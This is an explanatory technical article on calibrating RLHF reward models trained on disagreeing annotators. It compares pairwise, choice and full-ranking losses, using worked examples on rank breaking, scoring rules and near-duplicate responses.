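# Calibration of reward models trained on disagreeing annotators: pairwise losses, choice losses and the tests that separate them

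## What does it mean for a reward model to be calibrated when annotators disagree?

A reward model is a program that scores each response to a prompt with a single number, where a higher score means a more preferred response. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. From the second step on, the reward model stands in for the people who judged the responses, which is a problem when those people disagreed.

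A reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns its internal representation of a text into one number. Annotators seldom supply such numbers directly. Most often they see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, perhaps on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with or without a tie in the middle. Teams commonly keep only the direction of the preference and discard its strength. In another format, annotators pick one response from several, as users of image generators such as Midjourney do when they choose one picture from a batch. Annotators can also rank all the responses they see. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, they ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. The responses to one prompt that annotators compare form its candidate set.

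### From scores to probabilities

A score has no unit, and on its own it predicts nothing. It takes a formula, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, to turn the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 0.41 gives 60 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding the same constant to all the scores of one prompt changes no prediction. Multiplying the scores by a constant does change the predictions, which matters for calibration. The softmax generalises the formula to larger candidate sets. It gives each response a probability of being an annotator's first choice, and these probabilities sum to 100 percent.

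Each kind of prediction corresponds to a share of the annotator population. The pair share is the fraction that prefers one given response to another. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first response to the second, given the prompt. The first-choice share is the fraction that ranks a given response first in its candidate set. A response can have the largest first-choice share even when most annotators prefer another response to it. Suppose that, of 100 annotators, 40 rank three responses in the order A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, B, A. Response A has the largest first-choice share, at 40 percent, but 60 percent of the annotators prefer B to A, and 60 percent prefer C to A.

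### Two readings of disagreement

Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators pick response A over response B. The split could be due to noise, with all the annotators sharing a standard by which A is slightly better and each having a 60 percent chance of picking it on any given occasion. The Bradley-Terry model fits this interpretation well, because in Lambert's account every item has a latent strength and observed choices are a noisy reflection of it. Under this interpretation, a prediction of 60 percent means that A has a weak advantage, and collecting more votes makes sense because the majority will eventually settle on A.

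The split can also reflect a real difference in preferences. Suppose sixty people want A, forty want B, and all of them would answer the same way next week. Then 60 percent is the share of the population that prefers A, and there are no errors for further votes to correct. If a developer tunes a language model to produce A every time, two in five users get the response they didn't want.

If a hundred people vote once each and about sixty choose A, the split could come from lasting differences between people or from noise in each person's answers. Asking the same people twice helps distinguish the two. If the split is pure noise, each person chooses A with probability 0.6 each time, so their two answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent, while under lasting differences they always match.

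Few preference datasets contain repeats of this kind. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small set. Ten participants judged pairs of responses to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs three days later with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response again in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. The rate was 74 percent where they had first called one response much better and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better. If all comparisons were alike and nobody switched to a tie, people who choose their favoured response 80 percent of the time would produce the same overall figure (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). This is a lot of inconsistency within individuals, but participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the mismatches may be switches to a tie rather than reversals. Ten people is also a very small sample.

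This kind of inconsistency need not be noise around a real preference either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 44 repeats with large score differences, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no preference. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. They selected these 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are in general. But the cases suggest that disagreement can come from something other than noise or lasting differences. Someone who picks A three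 times in four may have a real but weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible. Someone else may produce the same vote count with no preference, or by reacting to the wording or the order of presentation.

The most direct evidence here for lasting differences comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), who examined two datasets with several judgements per pair in *Diverging Preferences*. Annotators had conflicting preferences on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on 24 percent in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. (Both counts leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.) The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes, often several to a pair. They conclude that matters such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influence over 75 percent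 of the disagreements. Length alone played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref cases and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses played a part in 14 and 24 percent. A person who likes short answers today will plausibly like them tomorrow, but Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the texts and did not test whether the same annotator would repeat the same choice.

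Both readings are probably right about some of the data, in proportions that nobody has measured well. Calibration can be defined without knowing those proportions, because whatever the source of the split, a randomly drawn annotator has some probability of picking A, and a prediction can match that probability or miss it. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, assume that all annotators draw their answers from one common distribution, much as on the noise reading, whereas Halpern and colleagues assume that each annotator has a fixed preference. Both end up with one true probability per item. Individual preferences cannot be recovered from these probabilities because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, infinitely many different mixtures of preferences produce the same pair shares.

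### Calibration and share error

A model is calibrated if events to which it assigns probability q happen a fraction q of the time. To check a reward model, one could gather every pair of responses for which it predicts that 60 percent of annotators will prefer the first, and count the votes. If the model is calibrated, about 60 percent of the votes will be for the first response.

Calibration is defined over groups of cases, and a group's average can hide errors in individual cases. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from weather forecasting. A forecast gives a 30 percent chance of rain on two equally common kinds of day, but it rains 20 percent of the time on one kind and 40 percent on the other. The forecast is calibrated because it rains 30 percent of the time overall, even though the probability it gives is wrong for every day.

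A reward model that predicts 50 percent for every pair can be perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it cannot distinguish a careful answer from gibberish. If the order of the responses in each pair is random, the first response wins half of the votes in the long run, which matches the prediction.

Share error is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the true share on a single item, and it can be averaged over items. It is a stricter standard than calibration, because any model with zero share error is calibrated, but many calibrated models have a large share error. Suppose that 90 percent of annotators prefer the first response on half of the pairs, and only 10 percent do on the other half. The model that always predicts 50 percent has a share error of (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.16 on every pair, while a model that predicts 90 and 10 percent on the right pairs has a share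 error of zero.

The literature has no settled name for share error. Halpern and colleagues call their version "pairwise calibration" and apply it to a collection of reward models, where the prediction is the weighted fraction of models that ranks one response above the other. Baan and colleagues also argue for comparing item by item, but use an absolute gap instead of a squared one. Every version is hard to measure because it requires the true share, and a handful of votes gives only a rough estimate of it. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which describes how to train language models to compare two responses and state a probability, found that most existing datasets had too few raters per item for reliable probability estimates, so it used labels generated by Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash instead.

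### Four measures on one small test

Evaluators therefore usually score predictions against votes. In a hypothetical test of ten pairs with one vote each, a reward model assigns the higher-scoring response in every pair an 80 percent chance of being picked, and annotators pick that response for seven of the ten.

Accuracy is the fraction of votes that go to the response with the higher score. Here it is 7/10, or 0.70.

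Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual vote. Each of the seven hits contributes 0.22 (−ln 0.8) and each of the three misses contributes 1.61 (−ln 0.2), for an average of 0.64. Lower is better, and a confident miss raises the loss a lot.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0, and lower is better. Here it is (7 × 0.2² + 3 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.22.

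Expected calibration error sorts the predictions into bins by the model's confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and the fraction correct in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by bin size. Here all ten predictions fall into one bin, so the error is |0.70 − 0.80| = 0.10.

Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means that their expected value is best when the model reports the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true share is p and the model predicts q, the expected score on a single vote is

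p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (q − p)² is the share error. The other term depends only on how divided the annotators are, so no model can reduce it. Although a single vote doesn't reveal the share behind it, two models scored on the same votes will therefore differ in expected Brier score by exactly the difference in their share errors. Expected calibration error lacks this property, because the model that always predicts 50 percent would score perfectly in the long run.

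Calibration also depends on which outcome counts as correct. Many test sets reduce several votes on an item to the majority label. Baan and colleagues show how this affects expected calibration error on ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human votes per item on whether one piece of text follows from another. Scored against majority labels, an oracle that predicts the human vote shares exactly has an expected calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary text classifier. When votes split 60–40, the oracle gives its top choice 60 percent, but that choice always matches the majority label, so the calculation treats a correct description of the annotators as 40 points of underconfidence. Calibration to people therefore has to be measured against their votes rather than the majority label.

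### Why accuracy does not measure calibration

Now multiply every score by three. The larger of any two scores is still the larger, so every ranking stays as it was and accuracy cannot change. But every gap triples, and every probability other than 50 percent moves further from the middle. A prediction of 60 percent becomes 77 percent, and one of 80 percent becomes 98. How far apart the scores are overall is their scale. On the ten-pair test, changing only the scale gives these results:

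| Scores | Prediction | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| multiplied by 0.61 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| unchanged | 80% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| multiplied by 3 | 98% | 0.70 | 1.26 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Real models behave in the same way. Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides all of a model's scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. This can correct the model's overall confidence, but it adds no information about which items divide people. When Baan and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa, accuracy stayed at 0.74 and expected calibration error against majority labels fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average per-item gap between the model's probabilities and the human vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

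Open reward models are sometimes corrected in a similar way. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) raises the concern that such models are overconfident, and recalibrates two sources of preference probabilities by histogram binning, which replaces the predictions in each bin with the frequency observed there. Predicted and observed frequencies matched more closely afterwards for both sources.

Thies and colleagues found a strong but imperfect correlation between accuracy and calibration among reward models on a popular benchmark. Perhaps models that have learned more about responses tend to do better on both. But the correlation only describes the models people happen to have trained. It doesn't have to hold, because multiplying a model's scores by a positive constant changes its calibration without changing its accuracy.

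Two reward models can thus rank responses equally well but predict different levels of disagreement among people. One might give a response a 55 percent chance of being preferred where the other gives it 95 percent, and both would score the same on an accuracy test. Overconfidence on divided pairs also occurs in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a large open reward model, on MultiPref. It gave its favoured response an average probability of 84 percent on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and 76 percent on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Developers can fit scores to pairs or to whole candidate sets, and it remains unclear whether that choice changes what a model predicts about disagreement, even when the rankings stay the same.

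## How do losses over pairs and over whole candidate sets work?

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model's predictions fit the annotators' answers. During training, a program computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out how a small change in each score would affect it, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The three losses compared here are log losses, and they differ in what counts as the annotator's answer: the winner of a pair, the favourite in a candidate set, or a complete ranking.

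### The three formulas

Write s_A for the score of response A. If an annotator prefers A to B, the pairwise loss is −ln of the Bradley-Terry probability:

pairwise loss = −ln [ 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)) ]

The pairwise loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and approaches zero as A's lead grows. When A is far behind, the loss rises by about one for each further point of score gap.

If the annotator sees A, B, C and D and picks A, the choice loss is −ln of A's softmax probability:

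choice loss = −ln [ e^s_A / (e^s_A + e^s_B + e^s_C + e^s_D) ]

When several annotators have each picked a favourite, the target can be the shares of their first choices. With t_A for the share that picked A and p_A for A's softmax probability, the loss becomes

choice loss with shares = −(t_A ln p_A + t_B ln p_B + t_C ln p_C + t_D ln p_D)

This loss is the average of the losses on the individual votes. With a single vote, one share is 1 and the rest are 0.

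The full-ranking loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of first choices. The annotator picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. The ranking A, B, C, D therefore has the probability

P(A, B, C, D) = e^s_A / (e^s_A + e^s_B + e^s_C + e^s_D) × e^s_B / (e^s_B + e^s_C + e^s_D) × e^s_C / (e^s_C + e^s_D)

and the full-ranking loss is −ln of this product, which is the sum of three choice losses over shrinking candidate sets.

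All three losses are the same with only two candidates, so they can differ only on sets of three or more. Dividing the top and bottom of the choice probability e^s_A / (e^s_A + e^s_B) by e^s_A gives the pairwise probability 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), and a ranking of two responses has only one round. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the choice loss to train a reward model for images and video, because one formula covers both pairs and larger sets. Of their 436,000 preference samples, 35 percent have more than two ranked responses.

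A common motivation for the Plackett-Luce model is that annotators' judgements are noisy. In *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, Khetan and Oh (2016) describe a model in which each item has a fixed score, an annotator's impression of the item is that score plus a random error, and the annotator sorts the items by impression. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce formula exactly.

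The formulas are also consistent with each other. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of the three rankings of A, B and C that place A above C in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. B's score cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry probability for A against C. One set of scores thus implies pair, first-choice and ranking probabilities, whichever loss produced the scores.

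### Best of four in 2019, all pairs in 2022

Early work on language models used the choice loss. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Their annotators picked the best of four outputs rather than two, which made fuller use of the time they took to read a long prompt. The team fitted the reward model with a softmax over the four scores (the printed formula lacks its minus sign), using 5,000 choices for the style tasks and 60,000 for summarisation. On four-way comparisons for sentiment and for one of the summarisation datasets, the researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing.

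For OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), annotators ranked whole candidate sets to speed up collection. The team split each ranking into all of its pairs and applied the pairwise loss. At first they shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, and the reward model overfit in a single pass, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. They attribute this to the fact that each of K responses appears in K − 1 pairs. In a ranking of nine, one response can therefore contribute to eight separate updates, so one pass over the shuffled pairs repeats the same texts much as several passes would.

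They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch element. The model then processes each response once, all the pairs share the resulting scores, and the prompt produces one combined update. They report that the overfitting stopped and that accuracy and log loss on held-out data were much better. The loss was still a sum over pairs and only the batching changed, so the result doesn't show whether a choice loss would have done better or worse, although it is sometimes taken as support for training on whole candidate sets.

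Pairs are still the usual format. Lambert's textbook starts from a Bradley-Terry reward model and lists the loss over K candidates among the "other" variants.

### Where each loss pushes the scores

The gradient of a loss shows how strongly each score affects it, and training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss. For the choice loss the derivation is short. If the annotator picks A, the loss can be written as

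−s_A + ln(e^s_A + e^s_B + e^s_C + e^s_D)

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to any score s_i is e^s_i divided by the sum, which is the softmax probability p_i. Training therefore lowers each loser's score in proportion to its predicted probability and raises the winner's score in proportion to 1 − p_A. If the targets are shares, the gradient for response i is p_i − t_i, where t_i is its target share, so a response's score falls when its predicted share is too large and rises when it is too small.

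The pairwise loss is the same formula with two candidates. Its gradient moves the loser's score down by the probability the model gave that candidate of winning, and the winner's score up by the same amount. The gradient of the full-ranking loss is the sum of the gradients from each round.

Suppose a model gives responses A, B, C and D scores of 0, 2, 0 and 0, and the annotator picks A instead of B, the highest-scoring response. Since e² is 7.39, the softmax probabilities are 7.39/10.39 = 0.71 for B and 1/10.39 = 0.10 for each of the others. We can also split this choice into three pairs, matching A against each of the other responses. The model gives B an 88 percent chance of beating A, and C and D a 50 percent chance each. The last two columns of the table cover the case where the annotator then ranks all four in the order A, B, C, D.

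| Response | Score | Choice loss | Winner against each loser | Full-ranking loss | All six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | up 0.90 | up 1.88 | up 0.90 | up 1.88 |
| B | 2 | down 0.71 | down 0.88 | down 0.50 | down 0.64 |
| C | 0 | down 0.10 | down 0.50 | up 0.30 | down 0.12 |
| D | 0 | down 0.10 | down 0.50 | down 0.70 | down 1.12 |

The proportions of the pushes matter more here than their overall size, because dividing a loss by the number of pairs or changing the learning rate rescales all of them together. Under the choice loss, B receives 79 percent of the downward push, about seven times as much as C or D. Under the pairwise loss it receives 47 percent, less than twice as much as either. The candidates in a softmax share a total probability of one, so a high-scoring rival leaves little for the others, and the loss barely pushes them down. The pairwise loss compares C with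 A regardless of B's score. If B's score were 5 instead of 2, the choice loss would push C down by less than 0.01, while the pair of A and C would still push it down by 0.50.

The two ways of using the full ranking even move C's score in opposite directions. Under the full-ranking loss, C loses two rounds in which its predicted chance of winning was only about 10 percent, then wins a round against D at even odds. The win outweighs the two expected losses, so C's score rises. Under the pairwise loss, C's loss to A and its win against D, both at even odds, cancel out, and its loss to B lowers its score slightly.

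The two losses can differ in their individual training steps and still lead to the same end result. Training settles where the steps cancel on average over all the data. This happens for the choice loss when predicted first-choice shares match the observed ones, at least if the model is flexible enough to match them, and for the pairwise loss when predicted pair shares match the observed ones. Whether the same scores can match both kinds of share depends on the annotators.

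### How much each prompt counts

A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. If a developer adds up the pairwise losses, a prompt with nine responses (36 pairs) counts six times as much as one with four (6 pairs), although each came from one annotator making one ranking. The InstructGPT loss therefore divides by the number of pairs. The choice loss has one term per prompt, regardless of the size of the set. The full-ranking loss has K − 1 terms, so it also gives larger sets more weight (eight terms against three), but less so than the summed pairwise loss.

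Thirty-six pairs from one ranking also contain much less information than 36 pairs from different people. An annotator who ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C, so the third pair adds nothing. Votes on the six pairs of four responses could come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways if each vote were independent, but there are only 24 rankings of four responses. Nine responses form 36 pairs, which allow about 69 billion patterns of votes but only 362,880 rankings.

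Random error also makes the pairs dependent. If A, B and C have equal scores, A has a 50 percent chance of beating each of the others, and if the two comparisons were independent it would beat both 25 percent of the time. In the Plackett-Luce model it beats both a third of the time, because an annotator's unusually good impression of A helps it in both comparisons. The product of the pair probabilities is therefore not the probability of the ranking. For three equal responses the product is 1/8, but each ranking has a probability of 1/6. Statisticians call a sum of log losses over such overlapping pieces a composite likelihood. It can still lead to the right scores, but treating the pairs as independent makes the error bars too narrow.

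### When a single reward generates every choice

If the Plackett-Luce model is true, one set of scores generates all the rankings, and annotators differ only through random error. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, asked what a reward model would learn in that case from the full-ranking loss and from InstructGPT's split into pairs. They assume that the true reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of known, fixed features of the prompt and response. The weights must sum to zero and have a bounded size. In a language model, the features would be the network's output just before its last layer. Zhu and colleagues note that InstructGPT's training could change these features as well as the weights, so their theorems cover a simplified version of it.

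Under these assumptions, both methods converge to the true weights as the number of rankings grows, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that number. The error is measured only along the directions in which the compared responses differ, because the data carry no information about other directions. The full-ranking loss is asymptotically more efficient, meaning that with enough data its estimates vary less around the true weights than estimates from splitting the same rankings into pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove finite-sample error bounds that look worse for the full-ranking loss as K grows, but they attribute this to a loose analysis.

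When all the responses are equally good and each has its own free score, we can calculate the variances by hand, and the full-ranking loss is only modestly more efficient than splitting the rankings into pairs. The split needs about 6 or 7 percent more rankings to reach the same precision with four responses, and about 14 percent more with nine. Unequal scores would change these figures, and neural networks have other sources of error that could easily outweigh a difference of this size.

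Splitting rankings into pairs is called rank breaking. An estimator fitted to those pairs is consistent if it approaches the true scores as the data grow, and this depends on which pairs the developer keeps. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues studied several ways of breaking full rankings under the Plackett-Luce model in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*. The estimator is consistent if the developer keeps every pair, or only the pairs that involve one of the top few positions, but keeping only pairs of neighbours in the ranking makes it inconsistent unless all the items are equally good.

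An example shows why. Let A have a score of 1.39 (the natural log of 4) and let B and C have scores of 0, so that A beats either of them 80 percent of the time. Out of 30 rankings, the Plackett-Luce model then predicts ten each of A, B, C and A, C, B, four each of B, A, C and C, A, B, and one each of B, C, A and C, B, A. The developer counts how often A beats B among the pairs that survive:

| Pairs kept from each ranking | A over B | B over A | Learned probability that A beats B |
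|---|---|---|---|
| all pairs | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| first place against each other place | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| neighbours only | 14 | 5 | 74% |
| first place against last place only | 10 | 1 | 91% |

All four versions rank A on top, but two of them get the probability wrong, and more data won't fix this. If only the first-place and last-place responses are kept, A and B are compared only when the annotator's impressions of them are far apart, which makes A's advantage look larger than it is. Keeping only neighbours in the ranking makes it look smaller. A developer who keeps only the best and worst response to each prompt, perhaps to get cleaner labels, would therefore train an overconfident reward model.

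To be consistent, a breaking that pairs a position with any position below it must pair it with every position below it, all with equal weight. That weight may differ from one upper position to another. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, identified which breakings are consistent for their estimator, which matches averages instead of minimising a log loss. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, extended the result to the log loss on pairs, which reward models use. Pairing the winner with each loser follows the rule, so under the Plackett-Luce model it ends up at the same scores as the choice loss, though the steps along the way differ.

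Khetan and Oh studied incomplete rankings. Suppose that an annotator names the fourth-best of six responses, and says which three are better and which two are worse. Using every pair whose order is known gives inconsistent estimates. Only the pairs between the fourth-best response and the two below it are safe to use. By the same rule, an annotator who sorts four responses into a better two and a worse two supplies no safe pairs, even though the sorting gives the order of four pairs. The unsafe pairs may still be worth using when there is little data. In one simulation, Khetan and Oh found that inconsistent estimates can have a smaller error on small samples because they vary less.

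They also derived the best weight for each pair, which is one divided by the number of responses ranked below the pair's preferred response. In a ranking of four, the top response's three pairs get a weight of a third each, the second response's two pairs with lower responses get a half each, and the last pair gets a weight of one. Each round of the ranking therefore counts equally, as it does in the full-ranking loss. In their simulations of annotators who ranked only their top choices, this weighting performed as well as the full-ranking loss and better than equal weights. Reweighting the pairs might therefore recover most of the efficiency that Zhu and colleagues found missing from the InstructGPT split.

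### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

All of these guarantees depend on a property of the softmax. The ratio of two first-choice probabilities is

p_A / p_B = e^s_A / e^s_B = e^(s_A − s_B)

and no other response appears in it. If A is twice as popular as B in one candidate set, it must be twice as popular as B in every set that contains both. This is Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives. It explains why the winner against each loser is a safe breaking: among annotators who put either A or B first, the odds between the two are the same as in a direct comparison.

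People can easily violate this property. Suppose half of the annotators prefer a short answer and half a long one, and we add a second long answer that is almost a copy of the first. The softmax with three equal scores gives each answer a third of the first choices, so the short answer's share falls from 50 to 33 percent. But the annotators who prefer the short answer have no reason to change their minds, so the two long answers would more plausibly split the other half.

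Pairwise training may never present three responses together, but it still makes the assumption because it gives each response a single score, which forces the odds to multiply across pairs. If the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, the model must predict odds of 6 to 1, or 86 percent, for A over C, whatever annotators actually choose between those two. Using the same scores to predict a first choice among all three imposes the full property. Annotators with different tastes can violate either rule.

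A model can loosen the assumption without a change of loss by letting the score of a response depend on its company. A standard reward model scores each response alone. Yang and colleagues instead feed all the candidates into the model as one text, so that each response's score can reflect those that come before it. Within one candidate set the formula still holds, but another candidate can now shift the gap between A and B. The price is that a response no longer has a fixed score, and the order of the candidates may matter. (Yang and colleagues shuffle the order during training to discourage a bias towards particular positions.)

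### Prompt offsets

The pairwise loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so a constant c added to all the scores of one prompt cannot change it. In the choice loss, the constant multiplies every term of the fraction by e^c, which cancels:

e^(s_A + c) / (e^(s_A + c) + e^(s_B + c) + …) = e^s_A / (e^s_A + e^s_B + …)

The full-ranking loss is a sum of choice losses, so it doesn't change either. The gradients also reflect this. The upward and downward pushes in every column of the table above add up to zero (apart from rounding), so no loss directly moves the average score of a candidate set.

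The data therefore determine the gaps between scores within a prompt but not the prompt's overall level. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a piece of code doesn't mean that annotators would like the poem better, because a model that scored every response to the poem prompt 5 points lower would fit exactly as well. The network's level for each prompt comes from its starting point and from side effects of training on other prompts. Comparing responses within a prompt can't show whether that level is sensible.

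An arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards is harmless for some purposes. Yamashita and colleagues note that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt leaves the best language model unchanged in the standard set-up, where training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The InstructGPT team used this freedom to shift all scores by one constant before reinforcement learning, so that responses written by their annotators averaged zero. This shift could not align reward levels across prompts, because it was the same for every prompt.

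The scale of the rewards, by contrast, affects all three losses, but a developer can still lose it by normalising the rewards after training. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the outputs of the original language model, which kept the size of the rewards steady during reinforcement learning. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the predicted probabilities, so recovering the fitted probabilities requires keeping the standard deviation and multiplying the rewards by it.

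## What does each loss learn when annotators want different things?

The guarantees for the pairwise and choice losses assume that one set of scores lies behind every annotator's choices. When annotators have different tastes, the losses can settle on different scores, and more data won't bring them together. To isolate this effect, assume unlimited votes and a model that can assign any score to any response. (Small numbers of votes per item add errors of their own.)

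Suppose annotators compare three responses to one prompt. A1 and A2 are the same long answer in slightly different words, and B is a short answer. Sixty percent of annotators prefer both A1 and A2 to B, and the other 40 percent prefer B to both. Within each group, half prefer A1 to A2 and half prefer A2 to A1.

| Ranking | Share of annotators |
|---|---|
| A1, A2, B | 30% |
| A2, A1, B | 30% |
| B, A1, A2 | 20% |
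| B, A2, A1 | 20% |

Each long answer is the first choice 30 percent of the time and B is the first choice 40 percent of the time, while A1 is preferred to B in 60 percent of comparisons between the two. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the same shares in a thought experiment about the choice loss.

### Three fits to the same annotators

A1 and A2 have identical vote counts, so every loss gives them the same score. The only unknown is the gap between that score and B's. The predicted odds of A1 against B are w, which equals e raised to that gap. The model then gives A1 a probability of w / (w + 1) of beating B, and gives B a first-choice probability of 1 / (2w + 1).

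The pairwise loss on all three pairs reproduces the observed pair shares if some set of scores can match them all, and here one can. A1 and A2 are each preferred to B 60 percent of the time, which is odds of 1.5, so w = 1.5. Equal scores for A1 and A2 correctly predict an even split between them. But the same scores give B only 1/4 of the first choices, when its true share is 40 percent.

The choice loss is lowest when the model's first-choice probabilities match the annotators'. Setting 1 / (2w + 1) to 0.4 gives w = 0.75. The model then predicts first choices correctly, but it gives A1 a 43 percent chance of beating B. It ranks B first, although most annotators prefer either of the other responses to B.

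The full-ranking loss has two rounds to fit. The first is the ordinary first choice, which pulls w towards 0.75. In the second, annotators who began with B choose between A1 and A2, which has no effect on w. The 60 percent who began with a long answer choose between the other long answer and B, and they all take the long answer. Those unanimous choices pull w upwards without limit. Apart from a constant, the average loss is

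ln(2w + 1) + 0.6 ln(w + 1) − 1.2 ln w

Setting its derivative to zero gives 0.8w² − w − 1.2 = 0, so w = 2. The model now predicts 67 percent for A1 over B and 20 percent of first choices for B, and both are wrong. It also gives a total probability of 27 percent to the rankings that put B between A1 and A2, although no annotator ranks them that way.

| Training | Score of A1 minus score of B | A1 preferred to B | B as first choice |
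|---|---|---|---|
| all pairs | 0.41 | 60% | 25% |
| choice loss | −0.29 | 43% | 40% |
| full-ranking loss | 0.69 | 67% | 20% |
| true shares | | 60% | 40% |

No single score gap between A1 and B can match both columns, because one requires A1 to score above B and the other requires it to score below. Any reward model with one fixed score per response therefore has some share error here, regardless of the loss. All three models correctly predict the even split between A1 and A2, so a test restricted to that pair would find no difference between them.

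### The comparisons that each method keeps

The pairwise loss gives the same answer as the choice loss if it receives only the pairs between each annotator's winner and the losers, so the softmax is not the cause of that answer. Out of 100 annotators, the 30 who put A1 first each add a vote for A1 over B, and the 40 who put B first each add a vote for B over A1. The predicted probability for A1 over B is therefore 30/70, or 43 percent.

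The difference comes from the 30 annotators who put A2 first. They all prefer A1 to B, but the winner-only pairs leave out that preference because neither was their first choice. The pairs do include every vote for B over A1. The omission would be harmless under the Plackett-Luce model, but that model doesn't hold here.

The two methods agree for any first-choice shares, as long as every response has some first choices and the model can score each response independently. Let t_i be the share of response i. Among winner-only pairs, i beats j in proportion to t_i and loses in proportion to t_j, so the odds that i beats j are t_i / t_j. Setting every score to the logarithm of its response's first-choice share reproduces these odds on every pair. The softmax of the same scores gives exactly the shares t_i, which is the optimum of the choice loss. This argument assumes nothing about how people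 choose, but it does need a fixed candidate set for each prompt, because the two methods may produce different compromises between overlapping sets of different sizes.

Conversely, a choice loss applied to every two-response subset of a ranking is ordinary all-pairs training. So when a developer switches from all pairs to the choice loss on the same rankings, the predictions change because votes between losing responses drop out of the data. Weighting the pairs also changes the predictions. Khetan and Oh's weights made pairs nearly as efficient as the full-ranking loss in their simulations. With these weights, the 60 votes for A1 over B count as 45 and the 40 votes against count as 20, so the prediction rises to 69 percent, close to the full-ranking loss's 67. Weights that are best when all annotators share one set of scores therefore introduce an error when annotators' scores differ.

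Some datasets record only each user's top choice. When a user picks one picture from a batch of four, the pick contains no information about how that user would order the other three. The developer can only pair the winner with each of the others, and using the pairwise loss on those pairs won't recover the pair shares.

### Near copies

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, responses like A1 and A2 are called clones, meaning that no voter ranks another candidate between them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that clones matter more for chatbots than for many other uses of voting, because two chatbot responses may often be very similar.

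The errors grow as more versions of the long answer are added. With ten versions instead of two, each gets 6 percent of first choices, and the choice loss predicts that each version beats B 13 percent of the time. All-pairs training still predicts the correct 60 percent, but it now predicts that B gets only 6 percent of first choices, when the true share is still 40 percent.

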